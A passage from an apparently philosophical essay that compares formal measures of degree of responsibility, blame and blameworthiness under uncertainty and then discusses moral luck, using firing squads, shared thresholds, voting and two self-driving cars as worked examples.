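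## Measuring responsibility and blame under uncertainty

Expected harm does not determine how much responsibility each person bears for a harm that has happened. Several computer scientists have proposed formulas for this, partly because they hope to build machines that can judge responsibility. Each formula assigns a person a score between 0 and 1 for a particular outcome. The formulas give different scores when more people act than the harm requires.

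### Causal models

Many of the formulas start from a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with equations showing how some depend on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match and whether the forest burned, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is fire = min(lightning, match). To find out what would have happened without the match, we set the match variable to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate.

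Halpern calls a variable *exogenous* if factors outside the model fix its value, as with the oxygen in the air, and *endogenous* if the model's equations determine it. Exogenous variables are treated as background, and questions about what would have happened otherwise concern only endogenous variables.

Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In an election won 11–0, no single vote meets this test. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore loosened it, so that an act can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some changed circumstances. If five of the eleven had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. Any of the eleven votes could be among those six, so each counts as a cause of the victory.

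Loosening the test this far lets in too much. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's, which was just as well aimed, finds nothing to hit. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle's fate would have depended on Suzy, which makes her a cause. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy, and he plainly did not break the bottle. The version of the definition that Chockler and Halpern use has three conditions, which keep Suzy and exclude Billy:

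1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some change to the other variables, the outcome would not have happened without the act. With the same change in place, the act must still produce the outcome, even if we restore any of the steps between them to what actually happened.
3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous. "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" fails because the sneeze adds nothing.

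Billy's throw fails the second condition because his rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. This argument works only if the model has variables for whether each rock hit. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes.

Halpern accepts that two models of the same events can lead to different verdicts and that neither has to be the right one. He regards this as an advantage because people can then argue openly about which model better represents the world. It also means that a poor choice of variables makes a score less reliable.

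### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define an act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0.

In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to change their votes before any one voter's vote decided the outcome, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, the outcome already depends on each of the six winning votes, so each of those voters scores 1 and the five losing voters score 0. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter would score 1/501.

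These scores reflect how much backup the outcome had and are not shares of a fixed total. The scores of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, while those of the eleven voters in the one-sided election add up to less than 2. Chockler and Halpern use the measure of backup to check computer systems. If a part has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the system's working properly, the system can survive the simultaneous failure of two such parts.

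The degree of responsibility takes all the facts as given. The *degree of blame* allows for what the actor did not know. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the actor thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

In the firing squad, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who guessed from the weight of his rifle that he had a one-half chance of having the live bullets would have a degree of blame of 1/2. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

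When an outcome may have several causes, some of the responsibility scores being averaged can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely: Billy has already broken the bottle, the two rocks will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. In the simplest version of Chockler and Halpern's calculation, her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. They add that the score for hitting first falls from 1 to 1/2 if the model excludes the possibility that a well-aimed rock misses. Her degree of blame would then be 1/2.

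Blame can be much higher when calculated from what a person knows afterwards than from what they believed before acting. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises the chance that his neighbour Glenn will catch a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Before anyone falls ill, the chance that the spraying will make the difference is 1/10. Once Glenn has a cold, we can rule out the 70 per cent chance that he would stay well despite the spraying, so the chance that the spraying made the difference rises to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of blame uses the earlier beliefs, but they note that different legal theories have considered what the person believed before acting, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

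### How much the act raised the probability

A simpler approach compares the probability of the harm if the person acts with its probability if they do something else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build their *degree of blameworthiness* on this difference, but reduce it when the alternative would have been costly. If the alternative costs the person C more than the act does, the score is

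[P(harm if they act) − P(harm if they take the alternative)] × (N − C)/N.

C counts as zero if the alternative has a lower cost than the act, and the whole score is zero if the act makes the harm no more likely. If there are several alternatives, the highest score counts. N is a number larger than the cost of any available option, and it determines how far cost excuses people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. The difference in probability is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. His score is close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his life, and close to 1 if N is enormous. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, so two people who agree on every fact can still give Bob very different scores.

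People are blameworthy for particular outcomes. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever has a 0.8 probability of saving the sixth but cannot save the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it has no blameworthiness for the first five deaths, because nothing could have prevented them. Their blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no downside.

The score depends on what the person believed about everyone else, which produces its least attractive results. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0 because he did not believe he could make much difference,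 even though the hundred together caused the loss. We cannot object that their beliefs were unreasonable, because at least ten others did overfish, as each fisherman had predicted.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed the problem. They suggest also treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1 because it could have chosen to fish less. This leaves open how to divide the group's score among its members.

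### Dividing the blame of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and reduce that figure to account for the burden of coordinating. The group's blameworthiness is low if the fishermen share no language and cannot organise, and high if they could easily have agreed on a system of fines.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, we add the members to a group one at a time, note how much each person changes the group's score, and average each person's changes over every possible order of joining. They adopt this method because it is the only one that meets three conditions: the individual scores add up to the group's score, a person's name makes no difference, and someone who contributes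 at least as much to every possible group never gets a lower score.

In the worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of them believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes and that members could raise one another's chances by lobbying. Given her beliefs and the difficulty of acting differently, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. A colleague with the same beliefs who could have changed her own vote more easily scores 0.120. A member who held those beliefs and voted yes would still score 0.022, presumably because she could have done more to persuade the others.

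Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value, but leave out the cost of coordination. For any group of people, they consider the probability of the harm if that group behaved as it actually did and everyone else did whatever would make the harm least likely. A person's score is the average amount by which adding that person to a group raises this probability.

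They illustrate the method with two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. If a car brakes, the first still has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. They crash if neither stops. Suppose that neither brakes, so a crash is certain. The calculation needs four probabilities:

- If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6.
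- If only the first had braked, it would have been 0.2.
- With neither braking, it was 1.

Adding the first car to an empty group raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and adding it after the second raises it from 0.2 to 1. These increases of 0.48 and 0.8 average 0.64, which is the first car's score. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car scores higher because its brakes were better, so its failure to use them mattered more. The two scores add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both would have scored 0.

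### Three measures of the sixty actors

All three approaches give each of the ten marksmen a tenth if he knows that the other nine will fire and refusing would have no downside for him. To apply them to the sixty actors, we have to decide which facts to treat as background. Suppose the threshold is a background fact, so only people's acts can change, and the model records how many people act but not their order.

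If the threshold t is 60 or lower, an act becomes pivotal when 60 − t of the other people refrain. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(61 − t). That is 1 if the threshold is 60, 1/2 if it is 59, 1/31 if it is 30, and 1/60 if it is 1. If the threshold is above 60, no harm occurs and the score is 0. Averaging over all hundred thresholds gives Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60) / 100 ≈ 0.047.

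Each actor could have lowered the probability of harm from 0.60 to 0.59 by refraining. If refraining costs no more than acting, each actor's score on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0.01, the same as the pivot probability. If refraining costs half of N more than acting, the score is 0.005.

On Mu and Najib's measure, the probability of harm if a group acts and everyone else refrains is 0.01 times the number of people in the group. Each person who joins the group raises that probability by 0.01, whatever the order of joining, so each has a score of 0.01. The sixty people's scores add up to 0.60, because together they could have avoided the whole risk by refraining.

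The last two calculations agree only because the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, so every act adds the same amount of risk. The scores differ when the actors know more about the threshold, as the table shows. In every column, all sixty act, each knows that the others will, and none would lose anything by refraining.

| Measure | Threshold from 1 to 100 | Threshold from 41 to 60 | Threshold is 30 | Threshold is 60 |
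|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | 0.047 | 0.18 | 1/31 | 1 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Mu and Najib's Shapley measure | 0.01 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

When everyone knows the threshold is 30, no single act can make a difference, so blameworthiness falls to 0 for all sixty, even though together they are certain to cause the harm. The degree of blame stays above 0 because it partly counts acts that would have been pivotal if others had acted differently. In the original case, only 0.01 of the 0.047 degree of blame comes from the chance of being pivotal. The other 0.037 comes from thresholds at which the act makes no difference, so the degree of blame does not measure an act's expected effect.

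The Shapley measure always divides all of the avoidable risk among the actors. It therefore gives each actor 1/60 both when the threshold is 30, where none of them could have prevented the harm alone, and when it is 60, where any one of them could have. That seems wrong as a measure of responsibility, because someone who could have prevented a disaster alone surely bears more responsibility for it than someone whose refusal would have changed nothing, however many others were in the same position.

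The degree of blame has a different weakness, in that it depends on the model. If we treated the threshold as an endogenous variable, we could make any act pivotal with a single change, by moving the threshold to 60. The degree of responsibility would then be 1/2 for every threshold below 60, instead of falling as low as 1/60, and the degree of blame would rise from 0.047 to 0.305, although nothing about the sixty people or their knowledge would be different. Treating the threshold as background seems better here, because nobody could have altered it and the number of people who would have had to act differently matters more. But the formula works equally well with either model, so the choice between them has to rest on the details of the case.

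A model that recorded the order of the acts could change the scores again. If the harm occurred as soon as the threshold was reached, anyone who acted later would not be a cause, just as Billy is not.

### Uncertainty as no excuse

In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) think that measures like these let people off too easily. They call it "dodging" when people use a calculation to escape responsibility that they do bear. In one of their examples, a person aims a gun at an innocent prisoner and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. They hold the person fully responsible even if the gun turns out to be empty, because pulling the trigger might have killed the prisoner.

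In *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, Hiller and Heitzig (2021) imagine soldiers ordered to shoot an innocent prisoner. Each soldier can reasonably think that somebody else will fire anyway, but Hiller and Heitzig deny that this cancels any soldier's responsibility. They therefore exclude beliefs about what other people will do from their measure of responsibility. They concede that someone who could plausibly put the chance of another person's act at 50 or 90 per cent might use that figure to calculate partial responsibility, but they do not allow this calculation.

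Two measures in their 2020 paper apply this idea. One is the largest increase in the probability of harm that an act could cause in any scenario the actor cannot rule out. The other is that increase minus the smallest risk the actor could have taken instead. In a majority vote between a good option and a bad one, both measures give a score of 1 to everyone who votes for the bad option, however large its majority, because each voter risked casting the deciding vote.

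They do allow known probabilities to reduce a score in some cases. If officials decide an election by drawing one of N ballots at random, each person who votes for the bad option has a score of 1/N. Each such vote raises that option's chance of winning by 1/N, whatever the other voters do.

If everyone knows the threshold is 30, both measures give each of the sixty actors a score of 1, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives 0. The actors expect all 59 others to act, but Heitzig and Hiller do not let them rely on that expectation. In one possible scenario, exactly 29 others act, and one more act makes the harm certain.

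In the original version of the case, an actor's score depends on when the lottery sets the threshold. If it does so after everyone has acted, each actor scores 0.01, just as a voter does when officials draw one ballot. If it does so beforehand and nobody sees the result, each actor scores 1, because Heitzig and Hiller's definitions take the largest increase across all the situations that the actor cannot tell apart, and in one of those the threshold makes the act pivotal. The ten marksmen would also score 1 each, since someone loaded the rifles before they fired. Yet an actor who knows the odds knows the same thing in both cases, and the timing hardly seems important enough to multiply responsibility by a hundred.

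The example of the soldiers is persuasive, but it suggests only the narrower conclusion that people should not be able to excuse themselves by pointing out that others will probably do the same wrong. The sixty actors are uncertain about a number that nobody chose, so taking its odds into account does not let them use one another's conduct as an excuse. An actor might even accept full responsibility for taking the risk and still insist that the risk was one in a hundred.

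### Knowing how to prevent the harm

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from ignorance. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's statement of the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

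Their example of ignorance is drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that Bob cannot tell them apart, and Bob pulls the long one. He could have avoided this outcome by pulling the other straw, but he had no way of knowing that, so it would be odd to blame him. Following earlier work, they therefore require that a person also knew which strategy would prevent the outcome. They allow that people who do not yet know what to do, but know that they will find out in time, can be responsible if they then fail to do it.

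This requirement clears all ten marksmen. The one with the live bullets could have saved the prisoner by not firing, but for all he knew, someone else had them. The requirement also clears the sixty actors. If the threshold was 60, any one of them could have prevented the harm by refraining, but none could know this.

The comparison with Bob is imperfect because a marksman knows which choice is safer. Bob has no idea which straw to choose, and changing his mind would be as likely to hurt as to help, whereas a marksman who holds his fire might save the prisoner and cannot make things worse. He cannot be certain that holding his fire will work, but if responsibility required that certainty, nobody who merely took a risk with other people's lives could be responsible for the result.

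If an actor is responsible only when it had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome, nobody is responsible for many harms, even when everyone has complete knowledge. If everyone knows that the threshold is 30, no actor can guarantee safety alone, so none is responsible. Naumov and Tao call this a *responsibility gap*. For decisions in which everyone sees what has already happened, their main result is that a procedure has no gaps exactly when it always gives some single person, at some stage, the power to force either outcome. In their example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. If the committee decides by majority vote, no member is individually responsible, but the dean is, because the dean had the power to settle the matter and gave it away.

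In a group of equals facing a shared threshold, no one has complete control as the dean does. The sixty can avoid the harm together by refraining, but a test for one person with complete control does not detect this shared ability. Friedenberg and Halpern avoid this problem by calculating the group's blameworthiness first.

### Beliefs, intentions and the size of the harm

Anyone using a probability-based measure must decide whose probabilities to use. A person who carelessly assumes that the threshold is always above 60 has a degree of blame of 0 when it is calculated from their own beliefs, but 0.047 when it is calculated from those of a better-informed actor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver who thought the road was safe, or a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug warning, by what that person should have believed. Their formula and Chockler and Halpern's can both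 be applied to a person's actual beliefs or to the beliefs the person should have had, but neither formula can determine what the person should have known. When nobody can know the true threshold, that is often the main point of disagreement.

Intention does not affect any of these scores. A villager who takes an extra fish for dinner and one who takes it to ruin the lake are equally blameworthy for the collapse if they have the same beliefs and face the same costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, people intend to affect an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act been unable to affect it. The hungry villager would have taken the fish anyway, but the saboteur would not. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. The full definition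 therefore also considers which result the person wanted.

The scores also don't depend on how bad the harm is. A one in a hundred chance of breaking a window and a one in a hundred chance of emptying a lake both give a blameworthiness of 0.01, if the alternatives require no sacrifice. We can account for the size of the harm, H, by multiplying it by the score. In the sixty-actor case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure then gives 0.01H, the expected harm of the act. Chockler and Halpern's gives about 0.047H for each person and 2.8H for the sixty together, nearly three times the damage that could occur. Their degree of blame may still be useful for comparing people, but multiplying it by the damage does not give a sensible amount for each person to pay.

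These scores also do not weigh the good an act does against the harm. In the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure makes that person fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting the trolley was reasonable.

Most of the researchers avoid presenting their scores as verdicts on moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern hope only that their definitions will help to clarify moral questions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer blameworthiness, intention and causation as ingredients of a moral judgement. Friedenberg and Halpern call blameworthiness one component of moral responsibility and planned experiments to test whether people assign blame to groups as their account describes. Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility, though they think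 their approach could contribute to doing so.

Heitzig and Hiller ask how people should assign responsibility, rather than how they do, and test their measures against a list of principles. One principle is that when chance plays no part and a bad outcome was avoidable, some person or group must be responsible for it. Another is that everyone must have some way to avoid being responsible. Their measure of risk-taking satisfies the first principle but not the second, because when every option might lead to disaster, it assigns full responsibility whatever a person does. Subtracting the unavoidable risk solves that problem, but then nobody is responsible for some avoidable disasters. They conclude that no measure is clearly better than the others.

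## Whether the one who actually triggered the harm is more to blame

Suppose that two of the ten marksmen, Reed and Cole, both knew the execution was unjust. They had the same beliefs about the odds and the same intentions, and fired at the same signal. Reed had the live bullets and killed the prisoner, while Cole fired a blank. Chockler and Halpern give both men the same degree of blame, but only because their formula uses nothing except what each man believed beforehand. This leaves open whether blame should depend on those beliefs alone.

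The usual reason for thinking so is an argument about control:

1. How much people are to blame depends only on things they control.
2. Neither Reed nor Cole controlled which rifle held the live bullets.
3. Everything they did control was the same for both.
4. So Reed and Cole are equally to blame.

### What the marksmen controlled

The third premise is true by stipulation. Real marksmen would probably differ. One might have hoped for a blank while another hoped for the live round, and that could affect how much we blame them.

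Neither man controlled which rifle he got, but Reed had some control over the death, because the prisoner would have lived if Reed had held his fire. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, imagines a construction worker who throws bricks off a roof onto a busy pavement. If a brick hits someone, the worker can hardly claim that he had no control over whether anybody got hurt, since he could have chosen not to throw it. Tiffany also quotes Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, who describes a killer who checks every bullet, keeps the victim away from medical help and fires with the gun at the victim's head. Moore says that this killer controls the death, although he does not control everything that might have interfered. Reed had less control than this killer, because he could prevent the death but did not know that it was up to him. Cole had no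 control over the death.

The first premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that people are not to blame for things they had no control over. Reed could then still be more to blame than Cole, because he had some control over the death. Showing that the two are equally to blame requires a stronger principle, that nothing outside people's control can affect how much they are to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) reports that many people have thought immunity from luck essential to morality, but that everyday judgements seem to allow for luck all the time.

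The stronger principle is hard to limit, although it is appealing because Reed was merely unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that people control neither their upbringing nor the situations that test them, and that even their decisions have causes outside them. Reed and Cole, for example, did not choose to be born in a country with firing squads. If we discount everything that depends on luck, we can blame people for almost nothing. Nagel did not claim to have solved this problem. Anyone who relies on the argument about control has to explain why luck in results should not affect blame when other kinds of luck do.

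### Nagel's driver and Williams's agent-regret

Nagel and Bernard Williams introduced the problem of moral luck in a pair of essays in the 1970s. One of Nagel's examples is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. He has little to reproach himself for if no child appears, though he was just as careless. Another is a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. These are cases of *resultant luck*, which is luck in how an act turns out rather than in one's character or circumstances.

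Reed and Cole are also a case of resultant luck, even though somebody loaded the rifles before the two fired. As far as either could tell, they faced the same choice, and only the result differed. In the sixty-actor case, people share most of their luck. All sixty are lucky if the threshold is 85 and unlucky if it is 60. If they act in turn and the threshold is 30, the thirtieth person is unlucky to be the trigger, but that hardly seems a reason to blame them more than the twenty-ninth, since neither could have prevented the harm alone. The case for blaming Reed more than Cole is stronger because Reed's act was pivotal as well as being the trigger.

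Williams's main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so the painter cannot tell when he leaves whether he is justified. (Even success might give his family no reason to forgive him.) Kagan would disagree, since he thinks people who cannot know an act's results should go by its expected results, which they can estimate beforehand.

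Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab may feel terrible, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams called *agent-regret*. People can feel it only about their own actions, and it often comes with a wish to make amends. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed too readily.

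Agent-regret does not imply blame, so it could explain why Reed is worse off than Cole without making him more to blame. If Reed learns that he had the live bullets, he has to live with having killed a man. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, gives a similar explanation in terms of duties. Suppose two people each throw a rock at someone they want to hurt. One hits, but the wind blows the other's rock wide. Demirtas thinks they are equally to blame, but only the one who hit has injured someone and may have to make amends. Such duties do not require blame, since a man who accidentally knocks a stranger over ought to help him up. Much of the feeling that outcomes matter may come from duties like these.

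### Being to blame for more without being more to blame

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the *degree* of people's blame from its *scope*, or what they are to blame for. Tiffany illustrates this with two assassins who fire identical shots at a woman, both meaning to kill her. One succeeds, while a falling chandelier blocks the other's bullet. On Zimmerman's view, both are to blame to the same degree, but the successful assassin is to blame for the shot and the death, and the other only for the shot. He reasons that the successful assassin directly controlled only what she did, and the death was a consequence. There was "no fresh injection of freedom" after she fired to increase her responsibility.

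Reed is therefore to blame for firing and for the prisoner's death, and Cole only for firing, but neither is more to blame. So we can say that Reed killed the prisoner but behaved no worse than Cole.

Tiffany objects that Zimmerman's reason addresses only one of the two factors that determine blame. On Tiffany's account, which follows Robert Nozick and David Brink, the blame a person deserves equals the wrongness of the act multiplied by the person's responsibility for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zimmerman's point about control shows at most that Reed and Cole have the same responsibility. Suppose it is 1 for both. If killing the prisoner has a wrongness of 10 and firing a blank at him has a wrongness of 7, Reed deserves 10 units of blame and Cole deserves 7. (Tiffany does not think anyone can measure blame this precisely.) To show that they are equally to blame, Zimmerman also has to show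 that their acts were equally wrong. Tiffany adds a third assassin, who has as much control as the others but intends only to wound. Zimmerman would agree that this assassin is less to blame, so he has to explain why an intention to kill makes an act worse when a death does not.

A good explanation may be that an act is worse the more disregard it expresses for other people. Meaning to kill expresses more disregard than meaning to wound, but a falling chandelier has no bearing on how much disregard the assassin shows. Tiffany calls this view *Quality of Will* and accepts that it has some intuitive support. It seems a better reason to blame Reed and Cole equally than the argument about control, because it does not require blame to be free of all luck. On this view, a man can be blamed for an act that expresses callousness even if he was unlucky to have a callous character.

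Zimmerman also wants to exclude luck in circumstances. Tiffany imagines an assassin whose car breaks down on the way to a meeting where her colleagues bet on who will kill a certain woman first. The assassin would have joined in, but she never hears about the bet and never thinks of killing anyone. Zimmerman considers her as blameworthy as the colleague who commits the murder, even though there is nothing she is to blame for. By the same reasoning, an officer who would have fired but was ill on the day of the execution is as blameworthy as Reed. Tiffany cannot make sense of someone being blameworthy without being blameworthy for something. This objection is a serious problem for Zimmerman's wider theory, but it does not affect the comparison of Reed with Cole, because both fired.

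Demirtas accepts that people are to blame for particular things, but denies that they are to blame for the results of their acts. Once a person has set out to throw a rock at someone, nothing that happens next affects how much she is to blame. Demirtas argues that it would be odd if part of what makes her blameworthy had not happened yet, just as it would be odd for a friendship to have a definite strength before it existed. This is an objection to the view that the prisoner's death is part of what *makes* Reed blameworthy. But when people say that he is to blame for the death, they may mean only that it resulted from an act for which he was to blame, which is consistent with Demirtas's argument.

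### The case that outcomes add to blame

In Tiffany's own view, a death can make the act itself worse. People are normally to blame for what they do, and a description of what they do often includes a result. For example, a repairer who leaves a washing machine as broken as before has not fixed it, however hard he tried. Reed killed a man, which seems worse than firing a blank at him, as Cole did.

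Tiffany supports this with a story about two dancers. An assassin shoots one in the leg and ends her career, while a falling chandelier saves the other from an identical attack. Two years later, the uninjured dancer is a principal with a ballet company and the injured one serves drinks in the theatre lobby. Tiffany thinks it entirely appropriate for the injured dancer to resent her attacker in a way that would not be appropriate for the other. The philosopher Peter Graham considers a similar case, in which two people shoot at the same victim's leg and a stray baseball deflects one of the bullets. He denies that the victim could appropriately resent one shooter more than the other. Graham's example seems the fairer test, because Tiffany's dancers have had very different lives since the attacks, which makes it easy to mistake the injured dancer's grief for greater resentment of the person who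 shot her.

Tiffany also argues from unfinished attempts. Suppose someone fully determined to commit a murder spends a few days learning the victim's routine, and then the police arrest her for something unrelated. Her intentions may be just as bad as those of an assassin who actually fires, but few people would say she is equally to blame, even though only luck stopped her from going further. If luck in circumstances can reduce blame, Tiffany doubts there is a principled reason why luck in results can't reduce it too.

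One principled difference is that the woman under arrest had not yet done everything she planned. Tiffany points out that she could still have abandoned the plan, and holds that starting a plan and giving it up is less wrong than carrying it out. An assassin who has pulled the trigger can no longer give up the plan, wherever the bullet goes. Unfinished attempts therefore show that some kinds of luck can affect blame, which refutes the strong principle about control. But they do not show that Reed is more to blame than Cole, because both carried out their plans.

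### Luck in how much one contributed

When many people contribute to a single harm, luck may also affect how much each of them contributes. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein compares two cases in which two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same man and he dies. In the first case, either bullet would have killed him. In the second, he is unusually hardy, so it takes both bullets to kill him. Bernstein proposes the principle of *Proportionality*, that people's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution to it. If this is right, the assassins in the two cases bear different amounts of responsibility merely because one victim is hardier, which Bernstein calls *proportionality luck*. She treats pre-emption, where one bullet kills the man before the other can, as ordinary resultant luck, since the late bullet contributes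 nothing to his death.

Which assassins contribute more depends on what we mean by causing something. If it means supplying the energy that produces the effect, the ordinary man's assassins contribute more, because each supplies all the energy needed to kill him, while each of the hardy man's assassins supplies only half. If it means that the effect depends on the act, the hardy man's assassins contribute more, because either could have saved him by not firing. Bernstein does not choose between these meanings and thinks there is no clear rule for doing so.

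The same difficulty arises for the sixty actors. Suppose they all act at once. If the threshold is 60, each act supplies a sixtieth of what the harm requires, and the harm depends on every act. If the threshold is 30, each act supplies a thirtieth, but the harm would still occur if any one person had not acted. Lowering the threshold therefore doubles each person's contribution if we measure it by share, but reduces it to nothing if we measure it by whether the harm depended on that person's act. It would be strange if we had to settle on a theory of causation before we could tell how much to blame these people.

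Bernstein also argues that none of the leading theories of causation measures contributions in a way that fits our moral judgements. A scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test supplies far more energy than a politician who then breaks into the control system and presses the launch button, but the politician is more responsible for the launch. Simple dependence does not come in degrees, so it cannot rank causes. In another example, Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each, but nobody pays, and he becomes homeless. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible, although no single repayment would have covered the rent.

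Demirtas tries six ways of measuring causal contribution and concludes from examples that moral responsibility is not proportionate to it. For example, it takes less force to smother a child than a healthy adult, but people who kill children are not less to blame. In the example most relevant to risk, a man puts a poison with a 0.65 chance of killing into one person's drink and a poison with a 0.95 chance into another's. Both people die. Demirtas finds it implausible that the man is less responsible for the first death than for the second.

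That seems right about the poisoner, but we can infer little from it about people who merely take risks. The poisoner wants both people dead, so he is about as blameworthy as he could be in either case. A marksman who fires hoping for a blank seems more to blame if his chance of having the live bullets is nine in ten than if it is one in ten. The probability matters here because it shows how much danger he was willing to accept, not because it measures what he caused. So the relevant probability is the one he believed, whereas Demirtas uses the objective chance.

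Demirtas also argues against resultant luck in general, using a case in which a very large number of assassins shoot a victim whose protective shield only a very large number of bullets can overcome. Moore has suggested that someone who attempts murder and fails is about half as blameworthy as a murderer. If blame also depends on the size of a person's causal contribution, each assassin is only slightly more than half as blameworthy as a lone killer, because each contributed so little. Yet all of them deliberately killed someone. This is a strong objection to combining resultant luck with Proportionality. Demirtas thinks it would be arbitrary to accept one without the other, but it need not be. Tiffany blames killers more because they killed somebody, and whether a person has killed somebody is not a matter of degree.

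### Whether knowing the odds is enough

Most philosophers accept a *knowledge condition* on responsibility, which says, roughly, that people are to blame for a harm only if they were aware of certain relevant facts or should have been. In one of Demirtas's examples, two people turn on a switch together. One knows that it will electrocute somebody in the next room, while the other has good reason to think that it only works the lights, so only the first is to blame. The condition does not require actual knowledge. Demirtas argues that it does not even require a true belief, and Cole would be gravely to blame if he fired while wrongly convinced that he had the live bullets.

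Reed thought it 90 per cent likely that his shot would kill nobody, but he cannot plead ignorance, because he knew he was risking a death. A man who punches someone, meaning only to wound him, may kill him because of something he had no way of knowing. Demirtas thinks this man is no more to blame than one whose identical punch only wounds. People who accept that outcomes can add to blame could agree, because the puncher foresaw no chance of a death, but they could not excuse Reed for that reason.

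However, foreseeing a probability of harm is not enough for blame. Everyone who drives knows there is a tiny chance of killing somebody, and Williams's lorry driver presumably knew it too. He is not to blame, because the risk he took by driving was reasonable. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, likewise counts knowingly taking a risk as reckless only if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable. It ranks recklessness below intending a harm or knowing that one will cause it, and above negligence, in which the person never noticed the risk.

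In a group, the risk of the harm differs from the risk that one person adds. Each of the sixty actors foresees a 0.60 chance of the harm but only a 0.01 chance that their own act will make the difference. If recklessness concerns the risk that a person's own conduct creates, the smaller figure is the relevant one. Whether 0.01 is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be.

A marksman who carelessly assumed that every rifle held blanks would be negligent, not reckless. His blame is harder to explain because he never knowingly took a risk. We might trace it back to an earlier choice, such as a decision to skip the briefing. Demirtas treats drunk drivers this way, since they may have neither control nor awareness when they crash but had both when they started drinking. Without such a choice, either the marksman is not to blame or his failure to think about the danger is itself a blameworthy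 lack of concern.

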